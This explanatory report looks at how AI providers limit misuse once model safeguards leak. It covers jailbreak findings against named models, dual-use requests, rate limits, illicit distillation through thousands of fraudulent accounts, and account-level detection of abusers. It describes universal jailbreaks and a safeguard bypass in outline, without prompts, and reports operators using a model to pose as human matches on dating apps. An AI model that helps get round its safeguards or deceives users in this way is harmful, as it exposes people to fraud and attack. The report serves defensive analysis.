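# Limiting the harm from AI misuse when a model's own safeguards leak

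## What does it mean to assume that a model's safeguards will leak?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Criminals already use AI to run scams, carry out cyberattacks and make sexual images of real people without their consent, and developers worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The companies behind the large general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also add filters, usually smaller AI systems called classifiers, that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block whatever looks dangerous. Protections in the model or directly around it are called model-level safeguards.

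A leak is a harmful output that reaches a user despite the model's safeguards. A downstream layer is anything that can still limit the harm after a leak, such as a cap on how many requests an account may send, a ban on the account, a DNA supplier's check on a customer's order, or a patch on the computer under attack. Assuming that safeguards will leak means planning these layers as if some dangerous answers will get out whatever the developer does. It does not imply that leaks are common or that every leak causes damage.

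*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, supports this assumption, concluding that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". The AI developer Anthropic agrees, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the protections on its Claude Fable 5 model, that making any AI model fully robust is "probably impossible".

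### Two kinds of leak

Some leaks happen because a user jailbreaks the model, which means prompting it in a way that gets it to produce what its developer meant to block. Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that makes dangerous requests less likely to slip by. A minor jailbreak only gets requests in that margin past the classifiers. It hardly counts as a leak in the sense used here, because the output is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

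That distinction mattered in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Fable 5. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone from June 12 until July 1. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product and had a strong interest in the result, but comparison with weaker models is the right test, and other researchers can repeat it.

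People can disagree about whether anything leaked even when they can see the output. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek the same month on another claimed bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Other leaks involve no trick. Knowledge and tools are dual use when they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and a developer who wants to serve the legitimate users has to let some dual-use requests through. In a July 2026 follow-up, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

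- Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (an authorised attack on a client's own systems), are the daily work of security professionals and look exactly like crime. Anthropic blocks them until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, though it still blocks a large fraction.
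- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, should go through.

Anthropic writes that a legitimate penetration test differs from a break-in in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request can't establish either fact, because a user can lie about both. Bengio and colleagues give an example from biology in which someone asks for the key weaknesses of national strategies against biological threats. A civil servant and a terrorist could type the same question, and an honest answer would help either of them.

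Better classifiers only partly solve this problem. A developer can give them more context, and OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports safer answers even in severe cases where the danger shows only in the surrounding context, not in an explicit request. It also reports fewer needless refusals, so reducing unsafe answers doesn't have to mean refusing more legitimate requests. But when nothing in the context reveals the user's purpose, the developer must either block the request, which fails defenders, or answer it, which helps some attackers.

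### Leaks cost more than they did

The most useful public measurements of defeated safeguards come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose "red team" attacks models to find and report their vulnerabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but also a large improvement. For certain categories of malicious request, the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The UK government's announcement of the report said that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the red team, Davies (2025) said it had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. These appear to be three accounts of the same comparison rather than three separate findings.

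Davies also found that protection is uneven. It took about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but ten minutes to get other harmful content. Developers evidently put the most effort where they fear the worst outcome, which is sensible but leaves fraud and harassment comparatively exposed. Differences in capability accounted for under a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so a more capable model doesn't necessarily have better safeguards. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering investment, which means a company that invests too little can release a very capable model that leaks badly.

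The institute's 2026 results fit the same pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (May 2026) reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied for the test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published the same month, says the red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This was quite possibly the same exercise.

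Six hours is the figure for specialists who do this for a living, so an ordinary criminal would need longer or would give up. But the searcher only has to do this work once, because a universal jailbreak also works for the next request and for anyone the finder shares it with. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks therefore scores discoverability separately, and gives the maximum score to techniques that are already public.

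Developers' own figures also show that safeguards are improving but still fail. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) looked at company-reported tests of prompt injection, meaning inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards. Success rates had fallen over time, but an attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% does not translate directly into a success rate for real attacks, partly because OpenAI wrote the test. Classifiers also back up the model's own refusals, which should make the true rate lower, but a real attacker can keep trying, which raises it.

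Safeguards are getting harder to beat. At the end of June 2026, three weeks after Fable 5's release, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the model, and expert testers were still looking. Stronger safeguards will probably drive off casual abusers first, leaving the downstream layers to deal with fewer, more determined people. They don't make it harder to get an answer to a dual-use request that the developer allows, because the user doesn't have to bypass them.

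### From request to recovery

A leaked answer causes harm only if somebody uses it and several other steps succeed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the path from an AI capability to its effects through development, diffusion (the capability becomes available to users), use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular people.

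Suppose a criminal wants documents from an arms manufacturer. The request is for convincing messages to the company's employees, and a model may well comply, since a message asking a colleague to review a file is ordinary office writing. The output is a batch of these messages, and the action is sending them. Damage begins when an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's systems, and it grows if a foreign state buys the documents and uses them to copy a weapon. Recovery is whatever the company and its government can then do to close the breach and make the stolen documents less valuable.

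The table shows where downstream layers fall along this path, with a biological attack beside it for comparison. Most entries from the action stage onwards come from a list of resilience measures in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

| Stage | Documents stolen by phishing | Attack with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Rate limits, account-level detection | Rate limits, account-level detection |
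| Output | Watermark in the text, if the recipient's software checks for one | Little: the abuser reads the answer in private |
| Action | Staff training, multi-factor authentication, patched software | DNA synthesis screening, checks on who the customer is |
| Damage | Network segmentation, few staff with access to sensitive files | Early detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine |
| Recovery | Incident response, restoring systems from offline backups | Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics |

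Account-level detection looks for abuse across everything an account does instead of judging one request at a time. A watermark is a subtle statistical pattern that marks content as AI-generated. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Network segmentation divides a computer system into parts so that an intruder in one cannot move freely through the rest. In DNA synthesis screening, a company that makes DNA to order checks the sequences its customers request.

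Bernardi and colleagues sort the measures that come after diffusion by where they break the chain leading to harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use itself harder or more costly. For instance, the manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details hard to find. Defence lowers the chance that the messages succeed once they arrive, for instance by training staff to recognise them. Remedy reduces the harm after the criminal gets in. In their example, a company keeps some false and misleading documents on its servers so that anyone who buys the stolen data cannot trust it.

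That scheme leaves out rate limits and account bans because Bernardi and colleagues treat removing a customer's access as a control on diffusion and group it with the model's own safeguards. This grouping is reasonable for their purpose, which is to ask what society can do once a capability has spread. To identify which protections remain after a safeguard leaks, it helps to classify each layer by who must be in control for it to work.

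Provider-side layers, such as rate limits and account bans, work only while the AI provider hosts the model. Watermarking mostly belongs in this group too, since the provider has to apply the mark. Outside layers, such as DNA synthesis screening and software patching, work whichever model the abuser used. A provider can see a month of a customer's requests but rarely learns what the customer did with the answers, while a DNA supplier sees the order but not the conversation that led to it. Provider-side layers can act earliest, but they no longer reach an abuser who changes provider or switches to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outside layers avoid that weakness but are hard to fund. The hospitals and firms that must pay for them did not build the model, while AI developers, as Bengio and colleagues note, bear only part of the cost of the risks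 they create and have limited incentive to invest in resilience.

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Bengio and colleagues illustrated it in their 2025 update as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Their slices are the training of the model, the filters around it, monitoring after release and, last, the resilience of society. An attack can be hard to complete even if no single obstacle is very good. In the phishing case, the criminal needs a cooperative model, an account that survives long enough to use it, an employee who believes the message, a login without a second check, and valuable files within reach of that login.

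The glossary of the 2026 report defines defence in depth as multiple layers of "independent" safeguards. Independence matters because extra layers add less protection the more often they miss the same cases. For example, if a criminal takes over a trusted employee's email account, messages sent from it look genuine, so the mail filter and the reader can both miss them for the same reason.

### What would show that a layer works

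The simplest measure is the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that a layer lets through. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of legitimate users or orders that the layer wrongly blocks or flags, because a layer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. In June 2026, Anthropic openly accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Its new classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. False alarms matter more when abuse is rarer. If one user in 10,000 is malicious and a detector wrongly flags one legitimate user in 100, it will flag about 100 legitimate users for every abuser, even if it catches every abuser, and someone has to review those flags.

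Coverage is the share of all relevant traffic, orders or products that the layer applies to. Published tests tend to leave it out because they run on systems that have the layer. In a hypothetical case, a screen catches 95% of the dangerous orders it checks, but only 60% of orders go through suppliers that use it. Out of 100 dangerous orders spread evenly over the market, the screen stops 57 and 43 go through. Once buyers learn which suppliers do not screen, dangerous orders will shift to them.

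The speed of the response also matters. A ban a day late does nothing about phishing messages already sent, but it might still interrupt a laboratory project that takes months. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and that it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These are promises about process. Judging whether the response is fast enough would require comparing the time from the first harmful use to the abuser's loss of access with the time the abuser needs.

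A blocked abuser may also move to another account, model or supplier, which is called displacement. Anthropic's tests in June are relevant here because if every model tried can write the same demonstration, blocking Fable 5 from writing it delays an attacker by a few minutes. Anthropic in effect builds displacement into the product, since requests blocked by Fable 5's classifiers go to the older Opus 4.8. Its draft severity scale follows the same reasoning and rates a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools attackers already have. The scale's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely deployed software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have rated as severe, but the same output today rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

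All of these measures are proxies for harm averted, which is what people care about. Harm averted is the damage that would have happened without the layer minus the damage that happened with it. Hardly anyone measures it, mainly because the damage without the layer never happened and so can't be observed. An abuser who hits a rate limit and disappears may have given up, gone to a competitor, or been a bored teenager who would never have done any damage. The provider's logs look the same in each case.

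There is also no good baseline to compare against. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. For the gravest harms, there may be no events to count. A year could pass without an AI-assisted pandemic because the layers worked or because nobody tried to cause one. When harm does occur, the AI's part in it can be hard to establish because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, its causal role is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than the role of cigarettes in lung disease.

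Reviewing the logs can't prove that the safeguards held either. In the dispute that Kovacs reported, Anthropic said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. That finding is useful, but a review detects only what its methods can recognise, and an abuser skilled enough to get past the classifiers may also be skilled enough to make their usage look ordinary in the logs.

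Bernardi and colleagues recommend controlled trials and natural experiments for evaluating adaptive measures, and these are practical for some layers. A company can train half its staff to spot phishing, send everyone the same fake message and compare how many people in each group click. The difference approximates the harm that one layer averts against one kind of attack. No one can run an equivalent test for a pathogen, so the evidence for most downstream layers consists of miss rates and coverage figures, along with an argument about displacement.

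## What do rate limits stop?

A rate limit caps how much one customer can use a model in a given period. It is the simplest provider-side layer because the provider only has to count each customer's use and refuse requests beyond the cap. The provider doesn't have to judge whether a request is dangerous or a customer is honest.

### How the limits work

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the public documentation for its Claude API, describes its limits as of late 2026. Anthropic caps the number of requests an organisation can send a model each minute, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can send, and the number of tokens the model can write back. In Start, the lowest standard tier, an organisation can make between 1,000 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model. For most models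 it can also receive up to 400,000 tokens a minute, enough for about 400 answers of 750 words each.

The allowance refills continuously instead of resetting at the start of each minute. A cap of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a short burst can hit the cap even if the customer sends fewer than 60 requests that minute.

The standard tiers also have a monthly spending cap of $500 in Start, $1,000 in the next tier and $200,000 in the highest. The largest customers negotiate their own terms. Over a month, the Start tier's spending cap is far tighter than its caps per minute. A thousand requests a minute comes to 43 million in 30 days, and $500 would cover them only if each cost about a thousandth of a cent.

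Customers move up the tiers as they build a record of use. New organisations may begin below Start, with lower limits. Anthropic says these are part of how it prevents fraud and abuse, but its documentation doesn't list them. Rate limits also share out computing capacity and protect customers from accidentally running up large bills. A company whose support chatbot serves thousands of people at once needs many requests a minute, so the standard limits have to be far above what one person would use by hand.

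### Which harms need volume

A rate limit does little when a misuser needs only one answer or one working session. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which someone used Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic did not claim that the researchers meant harm, and its classifiers allowed the work because it was dual use. But the case shows that substantial scientific help can require little use of a model. A cap low enough to interrupt an hour of drafting would also interrupt most office work.

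Mass fraud is different because the number of victims depends on the number of messages. Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human matches. In two weeks of April 2026, the operation produced about 2.36 million messages and reached at least 25,000 people. Hiring people to write that many messages would be expensive.

Even so, 2.36 million messages in two weeks averages only 117 a minute, which would fit within the request limit of a single organisation in the Start tier. The monthly spending cap of $500 would be much more restrictive. At that pace the studio would send about five million messages a month, and the cap would cover them only if each cost a hundredth of a cent. The studio used many throwaway organisations, which resellers helped it obtain. It may have needed resellers anyway, because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude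 in China, so we can't tell from this case how much the caps hindered it.

Trial and error also takes many requests, though fewer than a defender might hope. In the company-reported tests in the previous section, an attacker with ten tries had about an even chance of getting past a model's safeguards, and no commercial API could cap customers at ten requests. Anthropic also describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests before starting a larger campaign, though Anthropic's protections defeated most of them. The Start tier's lowest request cap would allow that many requests in 12 minutes.

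### Copying a model as a test

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Illicit distillation means covertly copying a competitor's model in this way, against its terms of use. Anthropic treats it as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

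Copying a model is a good natural test of rate limits because it takes many answers, the companies accused of it have money and patience, and Anthropic has published counts of both the requests and the accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

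Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Under the limits published in late 2026, one organisation in the Start tier could send that many requests in under a minute, although long answers would extend this to several minutes. A cap per account therefore restrains a campaign like this only if accounts are hard to get, and they evidently were not. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

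The average hides a lot of variation. Moonshot's share was 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which implies at least 3,400 each. The September 2026 report covers further campaigns, and for four of them Anthropic gives enough detail to work out the daily use per account:

| Campaign | Requests | Fraudulent accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
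| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |

Zhipu's figure would rise to about 1,100 a day if the same accounts carried all the traffic that Anthropic attributed to the company in those ten days. Alibaba's accounts averaged one request every 100 seconds. Both rates are less than a thousandth of the Start tier's limit.

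The comparison is rough because these campaigns ran under earlier limits, and some of the accounts may have been in the tier for newcomers or on ordinary subscriptions. The spending cap may also have mattered more than the caps per minute. An account sending 860 requests a day makes about 26,000 a month, and $500 would cover those only if each cost two cents or less. Long coding tasks could easily cost more. A lab might therefore have spread its requests over thousands of accounts to stay under the spending cap, but it might also have done so to avoid detection or because it expected bans. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these motives.

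Alibaba's campaign shows how large distillation can grow under these conditions. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The periods only partly overlap, so the increase could come from heavier traffic in July, traffic Anthropic had previously missed, or both. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

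The attributions are Anthropic's own, and it is accusing its competitors. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made similar accusations in a September 2026 advisory, which names six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and describes them spreading their requests across several providers and routes. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who attributes the allegations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and points out that distillation is common across the industry. Tian formerly led a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic's September report also accuses. Neither of these objections concerns the number of accounts or requests, which is what matters for judging rate limits.

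Caps still raise the cost of a campaign. Suppose a campaign needs V answers, each account can get c answers a day, and an account lasts d days before the provider bans it. The campaign then needs V ÷ (c × d) accounts. For 16 million answers, with a cap of 100 a day and accounts that last ten days, it needs 16,000 accounts. Either cutting the cap to ten a day or banning accounts after one day raises the number to 160,000. If an account costs a dollar to set up, 160,000 accounts are a minor expense for a company that trains large models. At $100 each, they would cost $16 million, and the company might look for another source of data. These prices are invented, but they show why a cap's effect depends so heavily on whatever makes accounts expensive, such as identity checks.

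A campaign can also succeed with far fewer exchanges than these labs collected. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation at lower volumes, so halving the number of exchanges might not have protected it much. Lawfare mentions a much smaller case, disclosed by Google, of 100,000 queries to Gemini. At the February average of 670 exchanges per account, that would take only about 150 accounts.

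### Evidence from passwords and messaging

No public study measures how much rate limits reduce AI misuse. The distillation figures show how much labs extracted despite rate limits, but nobody knows how much the same labs would have taken without them, or how many less determined copiers gave up.

A cap on attempts can work well when an attacker can't get around it. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so if a bank blocks a card after three wrong guesses, a thief guessing at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. The limit works because it counts attempts on the victim's card, which the thief can't duplicate. An AI provider's limit is easier to evade because it counts requests per account, and an abuser can open another account.

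Bulk messaging is a closer comparison, since it also involves many people, who spread the messages. WhatsApp reported a 25% fall in forwarded messages worldwide after it set limits on forwarding. That is a large drop for a simple change, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The figure also includes jokes and family photos as well as false rumours.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, looked at harmful content more directly. They collected messages from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around national elections and mapped which groups had members in common. They then simulated a false message spreading through this network like an infection, varying the number of groups to which each person could forward it. A limit of five delayed the spread but did not stop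 misinformation campaigns in the public groups. The result comes from a model, and most WhatsApp conversations are private, so it's only a rough guide to what happened on the app as a whole.

Delay can still help when misuse does less harm the later it happens. de Freitas Melo and colleagues tracked images and found that about 80% of those shared more than once circulated for no more than two days. A false claim about an election also loses most of its force after the vote. Distillation is less time-sensitive, but delay still matters because models go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Slowing a copier down by several months would probably hurt it somewhat, but the answers it had already collected would remain useful.

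AI providers could themselves measure how rate limits affect misuse. For example, a provider could randomly give new accounts different starting limits and compare how much confirmed abuse followed. It would have to total the abuse for each person or company behind the accounts, because an abuser who hits the cap on one account may carry on from another. Counting by account would miss this and make the lower limit look more effective than it is.

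### The cost to legitimate heavy users

Daily caps would have to fall below six requests to slow the average account in Moonshot's ten-day distillation campaign. Many people use more than that in one conversation, and a programmer's AI agent can use more in a few minutes.

Even the present caps can interrupt legitimate work. If a small security firm in the Start tier uses Claude to look for flaws in its clients' software and reaches its $500 limit on the 20th of the month, it loses access until the 1st unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit. Flaws it would have found in that time stay unfixed. New customers, honest or not, get the lowest limits because they have no history, but someone who steals an established customer's credentials gets that customer's higher limits. Criminals in one of the hacking cases Anthropic describes used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Anthropic says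 it designs the limits to have little effect on common patterns of use, but it doesn't state in its documentation how many legitimate customers reach them.

Treating heavy use as a warning sign is gentler than capping it for everyone. NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually high use. A start-up on its launch day could look the same, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that attempts to tell a copying campaign from a large business customer can go wrong in both directions. The agencies also recommend subtly worsening the answers given to suspected copiers without telling them. Mistakes would matter more there, because a wrongly suspected customer may never find out why their answers got worse, whereas a customer who hits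 a rate limit gets an error message and can ask for more.

Caps and monitoring work better together than either does alone. An abuser who needs millions of answers can run a few accounts near their caps, which is easy to notice, or spread the work over thousands of accounts that each look ordinary. Spreading the work gets around the cap, but accounts run by one operator tend to share traits that monitoring can detect. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

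## How well does account-level detection find and stop abusers?

When account-level detection turns up abuse, the provider usually bans the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Anthropic also bans users who break its terms of service in other ways or who use Claude from countries where it doesn't sell access, so the total isn't a count of dangerous people.

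### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates serious misuse, divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. An investigation starts with a lead, often an automated flag from a classifier. A flag can be useful even when the model's safeguards have worked. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into mutations that enhance the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The classifier also blocked every related exchange. Anthropic still investigated, because the work was to take place at a military research institute, and found a covert platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models.

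Other leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for their government's weapons programmes. Anthropic learned of many of their accounts from public reporting and found more with the help of private partners. The requests themselves would have given its classifiers little evidence of abuse, because most looked like those of ordinary developers. About 61% of the activity was front-end development (building the visible parts of websites and apps), and another 26% was general programming.

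Investigators then look for related accounts, using traits such as shared payment methods or network connections. The account that drafted the orthopoxvirus grant belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to infrastructure shared with a group of fake accounts it had already banned. Linking accounts can also flag harmless activity. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russia-based team building software for a swarm of attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Leaving those eight open would have let the team continue easily, but the same reasoning could get an innocent colleague banned.

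People review the evidence and try to work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who they are. An account can be banned without identifying the user. Anthropic couldn't tie a Chinese project on anti-torpedo weapons to a specific organisation, but it still banned the account. Identifying the user matters more for the later steps, since a government can do little with a report about an anonymous account.

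After banning an account, the provider tries to recognise the same behaviour sooner next time. The 2025 report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for such activity and a second detection method, and gave technical indicators to partners. These indicators can include the web addresses and servers an attacker used, which other companies can look for in their own records.

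Sharing information between companies helps because abusers rarely depend on just one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes this point about a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. The dating-app studio described in the previous section also used several, with Claude writing the conversations and other companies' models producing pictures and short suggested replies. Anthropic alerted those companies and told Apple and Google how the studio had got its apps through their reviews. Banning only the Claude accounts would have left the studio with its apps, its users and most of its tools.

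### What a longer view reveals

The dating apps are an example of abuse that no single request reveals. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion product. No single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. Recognizing the fraud required looking beyond individual exchanges to see that the studio advertised its service as fully human while running more than 4,700 AI personas on it.

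A Russian procurement manager made even more mundane requests, asking Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Over time, the requests revealed a scheme to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses through third countries, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. Someone who saw only the request for a quote would have no reason to object, but the briefings made its purpose clear.

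Some people running covert operations also use the same chatbot for office work, which can reveal more about them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes an influence operation whose accounts wrote social media posts under fabricated identities and also asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports. Those reports revealed how the operators thought about their own security. Repeated requests can also be informative. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean hacking group that sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known software vulnerabilities and test demonstration attacks, though any one of them could have come from a company's security team.

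Waiting for more evidence can also make detection more accurate. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of an abuser's sessions and 1% of a legitimate user's. A provider that investigates accounts based on a single session will catch 10% of abusers and wrongly investigate 1% of legitimate users. If it instead investigates accounts with at least three flags in 40 sessions, it will catch 78% of abusers and wrongly investigate 0.75% of legitimate users.

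These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each flag is independent of the last. That assumption is badly wrong for specialists. A virologist developing a chikungunya vaccine may set off the same filter every working day. The provider then learns nothing from more sessions except that the user is a virologist, which it already knew.

The advantage also disappears if the provider can't link accounts. If an abuser spreads the same 40 sessions over 20 accounts, each account has only two sessions and can't reach three flags. Resellers create the opposite problem because many customers share one account. A single dangerous user may be hard to pick out, and banning the account cuts off every customer who shares it.

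### How many abusers does it miss?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) is the largest public study of banned accounts. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein all work for Anthropic. They chose the 832 from the accounts investigated and banned in that period because Anthropic had enough detail to classify what each one did. They classified the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity.

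Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat posed by the user, the AI's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts often multiply such factors, so that a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. The researchers added them instead so that the score would still reflect cases such as a user who has built working malware but has no known victim. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry defenders, and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

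The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Abusers may well have become more dangerous, as they seem to have shifted from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Requests related to finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while requests to develop malware and similar tools fell by 12%.

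However, Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic got better at recognising activity inside a victim's network, its banned accounts would show more of that activity even if abusers hadn't changed. The models also improved during the year. Since the score counts the AI's contribution, an abuser with the same aims could have scored higher in the second half by using a better model.

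Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, so that they weren't comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the remaining components. Skill therefore accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in risk (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used was about as weak a guide (r = 0.27), and risk did not differ significantly between people using the chat interface, the API and the coding agent.

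The tasks users gave the AI were more informative than how expert the users sounded, so a provider that concentrates on expert-sounding users will overlook many of the worrying ones. The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used AI for this had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Counting techniques isn't enough either, since the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 while using about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

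These findings cover only the people Anthropic caught. Skilled abusers are presumably better at avoiding detection, so the most capable ones may be missing from the sample. If they are, the correlation between skill and risk among all abusers could be quite different from 0.28. The score draws partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so it may be too low for behaviour the classifiers don't recognise.

For the same reason, the study can't give a miss rate. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 abusers in a year. If there were 1,100 in total, it missed 9% of them, and if there were 10,000, it missed 90%. The list of bans would be the same in both cases. A rise in bans is also ambiguous, since it could come from better detection or more abuse.

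A provider could roughly estimate how many abusive accounts it misses by comparing two lists. Say its own systems find 800 abusive accounts, while police and other companies independently report 100, and 40 accounts are on both lists. The provider's systems found 40 of the 100 reported accounts, which suggests they catch about 40% of all abusive accounts. That would mean there are about 2,000 in total (800 ÷ 0.4). Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. With abusers, the estimated catch rate is likely to be too high, because those who hide well from the provider probably also hide well from everyone else.

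Testers could also open accounts, imitate known kinds of abuse over several weeks and record how many of the accounts the provider bans. This would measure the miss rate, but only for kinds of abuse the testers thought of.

A provider can't detect abuse on another company's model by monitoring its own accounts. In May, Google reported that it had found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown software flaw in a mass attack. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, but it didn't believe they had used its own model, Gemini. It worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan.

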